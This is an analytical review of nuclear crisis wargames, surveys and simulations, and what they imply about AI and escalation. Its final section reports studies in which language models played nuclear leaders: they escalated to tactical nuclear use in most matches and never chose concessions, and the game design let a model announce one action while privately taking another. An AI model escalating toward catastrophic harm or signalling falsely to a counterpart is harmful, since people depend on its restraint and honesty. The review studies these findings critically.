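None of the 14 teams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used nuclear weapons, but three of the 15 at Stanford did, so a researcher who had run the game only at the first site would have seen no nuclear use.

Schneider and colleagues wanted to know whether fear or confidence is more dangerous. In this game, teams that had only the vulnerability never launched early, although many strategists expect a government that doubts its command system to do so before it loses the ability to launch at all. Many players on these teams said that the vulnerability made them more restrained. One explained that the team did not think its nuclear weapons would work. Restraint of that kind is less reassuring, because it may end once a government fixes the problem.

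Teams with the exploit were bolder. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the exploit-only teams used it, as did 92 per cent of the teams that had both. Of the 43 plans that described attacks on Other State's nuclear forces, 20 relied on the cyber weapon and another 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Schneider and colleagues call this overconfidence, which is debatable because the handout had told these teams that the weapon would probably work. The researchers' best evidence is that just over 30 per cent of the teams without such a weapon still included one in their plans.

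The evidence on nuclear alerts is weaker. In the first scenario, 22 teams with an exploit and 16 teams without one put their nuclear forces on alert. The two groups had similar numbers of teams, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five.

Some teams also responded to the vulnerability in a way that is closer to the usual fears about AI, by giving lower-ranking commanders advance authority to launch or by making the launch automatic. One wrote that it would "protect our NC3 by disabling to bring to an autonomous level". Another told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell Other State about the order. If that team governed State A and its commanders counted the radar as part of the command system, a drone of unknown ownership could set off a nuclear launch.

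Schneider and colleagues write that many teams turned to such measures, but they quote only a few and give no count. The teams also never had to deal with the consequences of an automatic system, such as a false alarm. Their plans are good evidence that people in the role of a cabinet will consider automating a launch, but it is unknown how many would go through with it.

### From cyber weapons to AI

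Nobody in the International Crisis Wargame used or faced AI, except for any AI that the automated launch systems might have contained. Applying its results to AI requires an extra argument, which is stronger for some uses of AI than for others.

The comparison works best for AI that promises to disarm a rival. Software that could locate every mobile launcher and submarine would give a government much the same belief as the exploit gave the players, that it could strike and the enemy could not retaliate. If that belief makes leaders bolder, the technology behind it may not matter much. But the players learned of their advantage from a handout they had no reason to doubt, whereas real officials would rely on engineers, intelligence agencies and perhaps vendors, some of whom would disagree. The game shows how such a belief affects a plan, but it did not test whether AI would produce that belief.

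The argument is weak for decision-support systems because no condition of the game resembles a confident but mistaken adviser. The cyber weapon changed how leaders could respond, whereas an adviser that wrongly blamed State B for the drone would change what they thought had happened.

The effects of uncertainty are also hard to generalise about. In the CSIS games, players who were uncertain about the enemy's AI attacked harder, whereas in Schneider and colleagues' game, players who were uncertain about their own command system held back. Both results could be right, because doubting your own missiles is a reason for caution, while not knowing how the enemy makes decisions might be a reason to destroy its weapons quickly. Writers who claim that "technological uncertainty causes escalation" should therefore specify what is uncertain and to whom.

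*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) links the two technologies more directly. Modern warning systems combine data from many sensors in a few processing centres, increasingly with machine learning. This makes the loss of one sensor less serious but makes the processing centres attractive targets. Schneider thinks the most dangerous attack would leave such a centre running and feed it false data, so that its operators either believe a false picture or stop trusting the system. This argument is theoretical and draws partly on the earlier wargame. A later series of games, described in Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, comes closer to testing it. One part varied the structure of the early-warning network, and another varied cyber vulnerabilities in the weapons platforms.

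At least one experimental wargame, the US-China crisis game described in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), has varied what players were told about an AI weapon. Teams advised the American president on how to use the new weapon. The organisers told each team, at random, that its accuracy was high or low and that its crews had much or little training. This design can show whether people use a better AI weapon differently. But all four combinations included AI, as did the CSIS games, so comparing them cannot show the effect of having AI at all.

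### SIGNAL and the survey that disagreed with it

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and American national laboratories built a game simple enough to run hundreds of times over the internet. In SIGNAL (Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands), three players each control a country on a map of hexagons. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, but Orange does not. Players score points for building towns and bases, gathering resources and losing as little territory as possible. In each round, they place tokens to signal where they might act, carry out some of their prepared actions, and then collect income. Lakkaraju and Reddie report that an online game takes an hour to an hour and a half.

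*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used SIGNAL to study "tailored" nuclear weapons, which produce a small explosion or are designed to disable electronics. Some strategists think such weapons strengthen deterrence, because threats to use them are more believable. Others think they make nuclear war more likely, because leaders would be more willing to use them. In 209 games, Green and Purple had only high-yield nuclear weapons, which destroy six hexagons each. In another 216, they also had tailored ones, including one that destroys a single hexagon.

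Reddie and Goldblum asked 208 people the same question in a survey experiment, and the two methods produced different results. Respondents advised a leader in three situations from a developing crisis: a rival's plan for a new military base, a cyberattack by an unknown party, and a nuclear threat.

| | SIGNAL wargame | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 425 games | 208 respondents |
| Nuclear use with high-yield weapons only | 73% of games | 33% of respondents |
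| Nuclear use with tailored weapons as well | 73% of games | 64% of respondents |
| Change in the odds of nuclear use | × 1.02 | × 3.7 |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | × 0.67 to 1.57 | × 2.1 to 6.6 |

These percentages follow from the coefficients of Reddie and Goldblum's statistical models. Reddie and Goldblum write that survey respondents with tailored weapons were about three times as likely to recommend nuclear use, but that figure refers to the odds, and the probability roughly doubled.

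The survey and wargame estimates differ, since their confidence intervals don't overlap. A significant result in one study and an insignificant one in the other would not be enough to show this, because the second study might just have been too small. The wargame was also large enough to reveal an effect like the survey's. If tailored weapons had multiplied the odds of nuclear use by 3.7, about 91 per cent of the games with those weapons would have involved nuclear use, instead of 73 per cent.

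One likely reason for the difference is that respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had more nuclear options to choose from. The gap was smaller when they had to pick a first choice. About 9 per cent of respondents with only high-yield weapons ranked a nuclear option first, compared with about 15 per cent of those with tailored weapons, and this difference was not statistically significant. Tailored weapons may have made people willing to include a nuclear option among their recommendations without making many more of them prefer it.

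Choices in the wargame also had consequences, unlike answers to a survey. Preparing an attack used up a token, and a rival could retaliate in the next round. *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) suggests other reasons for the wargame's result. Green and Purple always had equal arsenals, which may have cancelled out any advantage, and having nuclear weapons at all may matter more than having a particular kind.

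Inattention does not explain well why the survey had the larger effect in Reddie and Goldblum's study, because people who misread a scenario usually make an effect look smaller. Surveys may still produce noisier answers. When Schneider and colleagues compared a virtual session of their game with a survey version, 97.5 per cent of the players answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73 per cent of the survey respondents.

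The methods did agree on the direction of one effect. People with tailored weapons used high-yield ones less often, as if substituting one for the other, but the drop was significant only in the survey.

Even a dataset this large can contain observations that are not independent. Reddie and Goldblum also analysed nuclear use by player, using 850 players instead of 425 games. The estimated effect and baseline are identical to those of the game-level analysis, and the margin of error is smaller by exactly the amount that doubling the sample would produce. This suggests that the analysis counted each game's outcome twice, once for Green and once for Purple. The conclusion does not change, because the effect was close to zero, but with a larger effect, double counting could make an uncertain result statistically significant.

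SIGNAL did not involve AI, but its results matter for research that uses questionnaires to study AI advice. Suppose a survey finds that officials who see an AI assessment blaming State B are twice as likely to tick "military strike". They may only be adding a strike to the options they would consider. Researchers could give the same assessment to survey respondents and to players in a game where State B can respond, which would show whether the players actually order the strike.

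Players used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of SIGNAL games, but only about 9 per cent of teams did so in the more dangerous scenario of the International Crisis Wargame. SIGNAL's players, many of them recruited online, competed individually for points over several rounds against rivals who could use nuclear weapons first. Players in the International Crisis Wargame were mostly experienced professionals, who had to agree on a single plan with the rest of a cabinet. Either experiment can show whether changing one factor makes nuclear use more or less common among its players, but neither percentage is an estimate of how often real crises would lead to nuclear use.

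## Why human players rarely use nuclear weapons in wargames

Only about 9 per cent of the teams in the more dangerous scenario of the International Crisis Wargame used nuclear weapons. American officials who played wargames during the Cold War were mostly just as reluctant to use them. If real leaders share this reluctance, AI would have to overcome or bypass it to cause a nuclear war. How reassuring this is depends on why players hold back and on what was happening in the games where they didn't.

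### What should have pushed them

Strategists have several theories of how leaders could use nuclear weapons without wanting a nuclear war. One is fear of a first strike. If State A thinks State B is about to destroy its missiles, A has a reason to fire first, and B has the same reason if it guesses what A is thinking. Another is use-it-or-lose-it pressure, which can build even in a conventional war. As bombs destroy A's radars, command posts and launchers, A's leaders may decide to use their nuclear weapons while they still can.

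In brinkmanship, or competitive risk-taking, each government raises the risk of war and hopes the other will back down first. The Watson Institute's *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* describes a puzzle in the theory of brinkmanship that the political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott have studied. A rational leader would never choose mutual destruction, so threatening it shouldn't frighten anyone. The usual answer is that leaders could lose control of events.

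A wargame can test the theories about lost forces by putting players in that position. It tests brinkmanship less well, because in most games events get out of control only if an umpire decides they do.

### Twenty-six games from 1958 to 1972

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Pauly studied the records of 26 political-military games played by American diplomats, officers and civilian strategists. Only some of their opponents had nuclear weapons. One game came from the Pentagon's Sigma series on South-East Asia, whose players included the national security adviser, the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Hoover Institution, *To War or Not to War*, 2024). Teams wrote down their governments' military and political moves, and a control team of experts decided what happened next.

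*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reports that players used nuclear weapons in only two of the 26 games. They did so when American troops faced serious defeat, and they regretted it afterwards. With so few games, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of nuclear use runs from about 1 to 25 per cent.

Pauly also looked at how players explained their decisions. Many gave more than one reason.

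| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Games in which players gave it | Games in which it was the only reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence: the enemy might retaliate | 12 | 5 |
| Practicality: nuclear weapons were not needed or would not help | 9 | 1 |
| Reputation: allies, the public or colleagues would think worse of them | 8 | 0 |
| Ethics: using them would be wrong | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| Precedent: using them would end a valuable tradition | 1 | 0 |

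The count for ethics is uncertain because Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, gives it as three in one place and two in another. Ludvik admires Pauly's study but points out that only deterrence or practicality appears as the only reason for not using nuclear weapons. The other reasons may have been too weak to stop anyone without these two.

Ludvik's more serious complaint is that Pauly describes the scenarios in too little detail, even in the online appendix. The appendix sums up one game as the "Poland crisis". If the crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, nobody needs a theory to explain why the players did not use nuclear weapons. If it was a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc, their restraint is much more interesting.

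Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's codings debatable. In a 1972 game, for example, players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced, and also doubted they could control escalation. Pauly counted this as deterrence, but it could equally count as practicality. Recoding a few such cases could reverse the order of the top three reasons, so the ranking is not reliable. The finding that players rarely made ethical arguments is more reliable, because the gap is so large, but it only covers what players said. An official who finds nuclear use repugnant may argue against it in a meeting by saying it would not work.

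### Two Cold War Games at RAND

Emery thinks something like this happened at RAND in the mid-1950s, when two groups of researchers built rival games, both called the Cold War Game.

The mathematicians wanted a game that could predict the results of a strategy, so they represented the world in numbers. For two weeks, players used chips and pegs to manage the economies, alliances and armed forces of 19 countries, in full view of one another. The rules set the losses from a hydrogen-bomb attack in advance, at 30 to 60 per cent of the target's capital and 15 to 40 per cent of its population, depending on the circumstances. In one game the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and the player running an invented Middle East then occupied them both. The final round ended in atomic war after about two years of game time.

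RAND's social scientists thought this design was ridiculous. In their own version, specialists played governments and could try almost anything. Referees relayed the players' secret moves and sometimes leaked them, while a "Committee on Nature" introduced events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of important people. They played the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. In the last round, 13 people, including three senior American diplomats, spent nearly all their time on it for a month.

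Nobody used nuclear weapons in any of the four plays of the game. W. P. Davison, a RAND researcher, wrote that players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility", and that those who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

Emery concludes that the realism of the social scientists' game engaged players' emotions, and through them their moral intuitions. This may be right, but comparing the two games cannot establish it, because they also differed in their players, length, rules and secrecy. Emery accepts that nobody knows for certain why the mathematicians' players used hydrogen bombs so readily. Recordings of the whole 1954 game exist, but RAND had no machine that could play them.

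The social scientists' rules also encouraged restraint. Most teams had to act as they thought their real governments would, and referees could reject a move that did not fit a country's past decisions. No government had used nuclear weapons since 1945, so a player who followed the instructions would have hesitated too. The American team had more freedom, but the game was played only four times. Even if each play had a one-in-three chance of nuclear use, there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing none in four plays.

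### Proud Prophet

An immersive game can still end in nuclear war, as Proud Prophet did in 1983. This secret Pentagon game involved several hundred people and ran day and night for 12 days, spread over seven weeks. The American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, John Vessey, made the final decisions through stand-ins to hide their involvement from the other players. The released report is heavily redacted, so War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* bases its account mainly on participants' recollections and a newspaper article.

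The game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, and NATO took four days to establish who was responsible. The Soviet side then invaded and used chemical weapons against air bases. When its forces started to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team replied in kind, and both sides moved on to larger weapons against ports and bridges, and then to strategic weapons against military targets. They explained their actions to each other over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Finally, Weinberger ordered an all-out attack. Rautenbach quotes the game's last message as "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here." About half a billion people died in the game.

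The message suggests that the players were emotionally involved, but not that this made them gentler. Emery may be right that emotion restrained the players at RAND in the 1950s. In Proud Prophet, emotional involvement seems at least as likely to have made the players angry as to have restrained them.

Proud Prophet is good evidence that the war plans its teams followed could lead to disaster. In the course of play that War Room describes, the American side worked through NATO's existing doctrine stage by stage. The Soviet team was made up of Americans following Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The game is much weaker evidence of what leaders would do if they were willing to abandon the plan, as Weinberger and Vessey apparently were afterwards. They rejected both the early use of nuclear weapons and launching on warning of an attack. People often treat the game as proof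 that any use of nuclear weapons leads to total war. The blog post *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end* repeats a popular version in which every scenario ended that way, but War Room describes only one course of play.

### Fifteen wars over Taiwan

The largest recent set of games comes from CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Confronting Armageddon*, Mark Cancian and colleagues (2024) ran fifteen games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2028, with 85 players in all. They varied China's nuclear posture and whether American forces were allowed to strike the Chinese mainland. The players were experts in military operations, nuclear strategy and the region, and many were senior. People from the American intelligence agencies played China.

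In 12 of the games, the China team saw its invasion heading for defeat. Seven of those 12 teams used nuclear weapons, typically between 12 and 30 of them. What followed depended largely on the American reply:

| American response | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw from the war | 2 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| Attack China's nuclear forces | 1 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| Attack cities, or targets inside them | 3 | A nuclear exchange that killed hundreds of millions |
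| Attack Chinese forces on Taiwan | 1 | A return to the situation before the war |

In an eighth game, an American team used nuclear weapons first because it believed it was losing. The umpires disagreed, because the team had suffered the heavy early losses that were normal in these games and they expected it to recover without nuclear weapons. Two China teams also opened the war with a high-altitude nuclear explosion meant to disable electronics. Even if those explosions add no games to the count, one side or the other used nuclear weapons in at least eight of the 15 games.

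That is 53 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in Pauly's games. If both sets of games had the same underlying rate of nuclear use, chance would produce a gap this large in the same direction only about one time in 500. Differences between the games must explain most of the gap.

One likely explanation is that the Taiwan games regularly put players on the losing side of a major war. In the models that decided the battles, China tended to succeed early and then suffer setbacks, so the organisers' assumptions about the fighting helped to create the crisis. Players also acted as operational commanders, which reduced the influence of politics, as Matthew Cancian, one of the organisers, explains in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). Real political leaders might have stopped them from using nuclear weapons. For this reason, the organisers warn readers not to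 treat the frequency of nuclear use in the games as its probability in a real war.

The games are more useful for comparing possible causes of nuclear use. American conventional strikes on the Chinese mainland did not provoke nuclear use, and neither did attacks on Chinese nuclear systems, whether deliberate or not. The China teams gambled on nuclear weapons because they thought defeat could bring down the Communist Party. In Pauly's sample and in Proud Prophet, players also turned to nuclear weapons when their side was losing a conventional battle. None of these games offers much support for the idea that players use nuclear weapons because they fear losing the weapons themselves.

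Smaller exercises on Taiwan have produced less pressure to use nuclear weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report* says the pressure was low in both of the exploratory tabletop exercises behind CNAS's *Avoiding the Brink* (2023). The Chinese side was still willing to consider limited use, because it did not expect the Americans to respond with nuclear weapons. That expectation would have been right in at least two of the seven Taiwan games in which a China team gambled.

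In October 2025, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, held an exercise whose scenario included nuclear escalation three weeks into a war over Taiwan. Keay and Peters (2026), in *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, report that the American side was at first reluctant to risk escalation, which they regard as a mistake that led to its conventional defeat. Even if readers reject that lesson, the reluctance is informative because the players showed it in an exercise designed around nuclear escalation.

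### Officials, students and the public

Pauly found that senior players were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than less senior ones. Ludvik gives the example of Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s and were much less cautious than the officials.

*The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, the Belfer Center's notice for a talk by Pauly, says that recent research has cast doubt on whether Americans share a norm against using nuclear weapons. It adds that the public does not make the decision to use them. Ludvik agrees that nobody should assume surveys of the public reflect the views of decision-makers.

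The comparison between officials and students does not isolate the effect of experience, because the groups differ in other ways too. Officials have careers to protect, and they play in front of colleagues who may remember what they did. In slides for a 2024 course run by ISODARCO, an Italian school on disarmament, the wargame researcher Andrew Reddie still listed the difference between elite and non-elite players as an open question. An experiment could help answer it by giving both groups the same crisis, rules and privacy.

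Very senior players are also hard to recruit. Anderson (2022), a former senior Pentagon official, writes in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations* that a colonel or someone even more junior often plays the civilian leaders in strategic wargames. In this respect, the 1960s games that Pauly studied may be better evidence than many recent ones. But nearly all the players discussed here were Americans, including those who played China and the Soviet Union, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how Chinese, Russian or Pakistani leaders would act.

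### Is the restraint real?

Some of the players' restraint is probably genuine. In one game that Ludvik discusses, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as they could, but the American players did not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. Officials who took part in such games also found them realistic. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton said that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are".

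The Sigma games correctly predicted that a major American bombing campaign in Vietnam would begin in early 1965, that marines would land at Da Nang, and that the United States would eventually send more than 500,000 troops. This suggests that officials can behave in a game much as they do in office. But some of the players were advising the president on the same war, which makes the similarity between the game and the policy less surprising.

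The setting of a game can also produce restraint that would not last in a real crisis. Players know that colleagues are watching, and some of Pauly's players worried about their standing with their peers. The roles they are assigned can also restrain them, as the instructions to most of the social scientists' teams probably did. But real leaders are also watched, and they have to consider their advisers, their allies and their place in history.

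The absence of real fear is harder to interpret, because it could make nuclear use either more or less common in games than in life. Anderson says that no simulation can reproduce the pressure of a nuclear crisis, and quotes Robert Kennedy, who saw that pressure overwhelm some of the people around his brother, the president, in 1962. Players who are not afraid have less reason to panic and fire, but they also know that nobody will die if they do, which may explain some of the recklessness in the mathematicians' game. About 65 per cent of 77 participants in games at MIT described their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense", though being involved in a game is different from fearing for one's family.

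Players may also have held back because most scenarios never created the pressure the theories require. Ludvik's doubts about the Poland crisis suggest this, as do the Taiwan games. The China teams in those games did not believe that the United States could destroy all their nuclear weapons in a first strike, and they were right, so the games did not test what a government does when it expects to be disarmed. The teams in the International Crisis Wargame that had only a cyber vulnerability came closer to that position, and none of them used nuclear weapons.

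Nuclear weapons are used in scenarios but have not been used in practice since 1945. *Politically unthinkable*, a 2024 article, attributes this difference to scenario writers leaving out the political difficulty of using them. The criticism fits the Taiwan games, whose organisers deliberately played down politics.

The evidence seems to fit best with the idea that players hold back while they have a tolerable alternative, but do so much less reliably once they think they are losing a war in which defeat would be unacceptable. It is hard to reconcile with a general aversion strong enough to stop experienced people in almost any situation, because experienced people used nuclear weapons in more than half of the Taiwan games. Part of this may be because the Taiwan players were commanders rather than presidents.

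### Restraint at machine speed

Even if this restraint is real, whether it would hold in a machine-speed crisis depends on where it comes from. Leaders with five minutes to decide may not refuse to use nuclear weapons as often as leaders with an hour. The reasons Pauly's players gave most often involve judging how the enemy would respond and what a nuclear strike would achieve. Those judgements take time and good information, and a confident but mistaken AI adviser could distort them. Moral intuitions of the kind Emery describes work faster, but the players at RAND had up to a month to become absorbed in their roles.

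If restraint comes mainly from being watched, it should weaken when a leader decides quickly and almost alone. Researchers could test this without any AI by varying the time limit and whether other people see a player's choice.

The most worrying explanation is that the players lacked pressure to use nuclear weapons, because AI could supply it. Software that could find every mobile launcher would create the fear of being disarmed that the China teams did not have. Autonomous forces that fought faster could bring on defeat sooner. The China teams usually reached their crisis between the third and fifth weeks of the war, after both governments had had time to look for a way out. A crisis on the third day would leave them much less time. Even with no AI involved, one American team wrongly concluded that it was losing. A decision-support system could lead a president to the same mistake if it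 were trained on too few real wars, or it could correct the mistake by showing that such losses were normal.

The games also move at the players' pace, a limitation that would remain even if every player in every future game showed restraint. A Sigma game covered two to four months of events, and the social scientists at RAND deliberately made their game slow so that players could argue. Nothing important happened during these discussions unless the organisers wanted it to. Claims about machine-speed crises are largely about what happens while people are still talking.

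Wargames with cautious players are evidence about the last step in the story of the drone and the radar, the decision to use a nuclear weapon. They are much weaker evidence about the earlier steps. State A's automated air defences might shoot down one of State B's aircraft before A's leaders have met, and B's defences might fire back. The leaders would then already be at war when they began their careful discussion. Their restraint would still matter, but if leaders refuse to use nuclear weapons in nine such crises out of ten, and automated systems double the number of these crises, the number of nuclear wars also doubles, even though the leaders are as restrained as before.

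Of the games in this record, Proud Prophet comes closest to one in which leaders lost control to decisions made in advance. Its players had days to think and a hotline to the enemy, but NATO's doctrine set out a next step for when each stage failed. A plan carried out by software would give leaders fewer chances to stop between stages. Whether they would use those chances should be tested with human players, not language models. Rautenbach notes that language models have tended to escalate in simulated nuclear games.

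## Survey experiments, and AI models as players

Senior officials rarely have a week to spare for a wargame, and a game with only a few dozen players can detect only large effects. Researchers have two easier options. They can run a survey experiment, in which they give a scenario to hundreds or thousands of people and vary its wording at random, or they can replace human players with language models, which can play hundreds of games in a few hours. Both methods produce far more data than human wargames, but none of the data come from people in a crisis.

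### Threats that a computer would carry out

Handing the launch decision to a computer might make a threat of mutual destruction easier to believe, because the computer would launch whatever the consequences. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea on the British public and members of Parliament (MPs) in *Delegating Destruction*.

In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies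 confirm that Putin has given the order.

Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether Britain should help cross it.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| What each person saw | One version | One version, with less emphasis on who decides | Both versions, in random order |
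| Effect of automation on the estimated chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher | Higher | None (about 39% in both versions) |
| Effect on support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant effect | About 9 points lower |
| Effect on the estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant effect |

Automation clearly made the threat more believable to the public, but its effect on their willingness to back down is less certain. In the first survey, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line when a computer controlled the launch, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin did. But between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it.

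The MPs' answers are puzzling, because automation made them less willing to cross the line without making them think a nuclear attack was any likelier. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for such an unfamiliar system, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters, but they tested neither explanation. The result could also be a fluke. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2 per cent of the time, and the researchers looked at three outcomes. A standard correction for three tests would lower the threshold for significance from 5 per cent to about 1.7 per cent.

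Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarise their findings in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* by saying that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the first of their three experiments found both effects.

The two versions differ in what triggers a response as well as in who makes the decision. Putin's threat concerns attacks on Russian forces, whereas the automated system would respond to the mere deployment of strike aircraft. A participant could reasonably expect such a system to fire before NATO had attacked anything, so some of the increase in expected accidents may come from the broader trigger.

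The experiments are good evidence that a government could be tempted to automate its nuclear threats, or to claim that it had. They do not show whether war would become more likely. If the threatened country backs down, the crisis may end without fighting, but if it doesn't, or if the system misfires, the launch may be impossible to stop. Participants also learned from the scenario whether the system was switched on, while a real cabinet would have to work that out.

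### Seven seconds to identify an aircraft

AI could also advise the people who operate weapons. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied when people accept such advice. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

After five practice rounds, each participant saw ten partly or fully obscured aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether this adviser had finished its testing and training, and whether the suggestion was right.

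Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. The suggestions were about equally likely to be right or wrong, so they contradicted people only about half the time. If nobody changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, people followed nearly half of the advice that contradicted them. The human adviser persuaded people more often than the AI did when both were fully trained, but less often when both were still in training.

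Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in people's background in AI, which they measured on an index from 0 to 1 combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, the chance of someone switching their answer after AI advice is 20 per cent for people with no background, 25 per cent for those with some and 16 per cent for those with the most. They conclude that novices are slightly averse to AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and the best informed are more balanced.

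The fall at the end of the curve is less certain than it looks. The published coefficients give 16 per cent only at an index score of 1, and no participant scored above 0.9. At the highest scores in the sample, the model gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for novices. The study also did not randomly assign people's backgrounds, so other differences between novices and experts may explain part of the curve.

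The advice was often right, so changing an answer did not necessarily show overtrust. Better evidence on overtrust comes from participants who had done badly when practising. The share of their changes that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose with their background in AI, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

People also switched about four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, whether the adviser was an AI or a human, so a study of AI advice under pressure needs human advisers for comparison.

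Horowitz and Kahn defend surveying the public on the grounds that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. This seems reasonable for State A's air defence operators in the minutes after the drone hits the radar, but a president who has to decide whether State B sent the drone faces a very different task. Mistakes at the operators' level can still kill people, as in 2003, when failures in the automated identification system of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents in which three people died.

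### What a few minutes with a questionnaire can show

Surveys are best at measuring how one piece of information changes a first reaction. Their samples are large, everyone reads the same facts, and random assignment makes it fairly clear what caused a difference. They can also reach people who would never attend a wargame, such as 117 serving MPs.

Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 pairs of experiments in which elites and the public generally responded in the same way to changes in a scenario. Other studies have found large gaps between the two groups in overall support for using nuclear weapons. A public survey is therefore a better guide to whether automation changes people's views than to how many leaders would support a strike. Even its findings on automation should be read with care, because the MPs did not share the public's belief that automation made the threat more credible.

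A questionnaire leaves out most of what happens between a leader's first reaction and an order. Respondents don't argue with a defence minister or hear from a rival, and no lives depend on their answers. In Reddie and Goldblum's study, the survey showed a large effect of tailored nuclear weapons that did not appear in the wargame.

Suppose officials in a survey were more certain that State B had sent the drone when the report blaming it came from an AI system instead of human analysts. That would be good evidence about the third link, blame, but weak evidence about the fourth, a response before attribution, because the officials might lose that certainty after an hour of discussion.

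### Experts and language models in the same crisis

Using language models instead of people would solve the problem of recruiting senior players, if the models behaved like them. *Human vs. Machine* tests this directly with a US-China crisis game. Max Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams advising the American president on a confrontation between an American carrier group and a large number of Chinese militia boats. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of players in the same crisis. An earlier version of the paper covers only 107 experts in 21 teams, so both sets of figures are in circulation.

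The researchers found no significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the oldest and least capable model was the most like the experts on this measure. With 48 human teams, the study was more likely to miss real differences than it would have been with several hundred.

Some of the differences pointed away from escalation. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let an AI weapon choose targets. The president instructed the team to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. Oddly, GPT-3.5 recommended firing at Chinese vessels more often with these instructions than without them.

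People often cite the study as showing that language models are more aggressive than experts, but that comparison depends on what the researchers counted as aggressive. Their list in the earlier version includes "Defend", "Preserve Status Quo/Deter" and collecting foreign intelligence, and they accept that the classification is subjective. None of the 21 actions was nuclear, so the game is not evidence about nuclear use by either the experts or the models.

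The simulated discussions were less convincing than the final choices. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers instructed the models to debate, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o did somewhat better than GPT-3.5. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the team did. Human wargames are useful largely because people reason differently and have to persuade one another, and these simulations could not reproduce that. All three models are now well out of date. Newer ones may simulate debate better, but researchers would have to compare them with people again to find out.

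### Tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 matches. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Panda and Reddie report that 95 per cent of the matches included tactical nuclear use and 76 per cent included threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

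All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Models reached it three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, which a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the results do not fully separate the effects of the two. The games with deadlines included crises about regime survival and fear of a first strike, which might have led to more nuclear use anyway.

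These deadlines also differ from the time pressure in a machine-speed crisis. They were turn limits, after which a losing side could no longer recover, and the models went through the same steps of reflection and forecasting in each turn. The result suggests that GPT-5.2 gambled when it was about to lose for good, but it is little evidence of what happens when a decision maker has less time to think.

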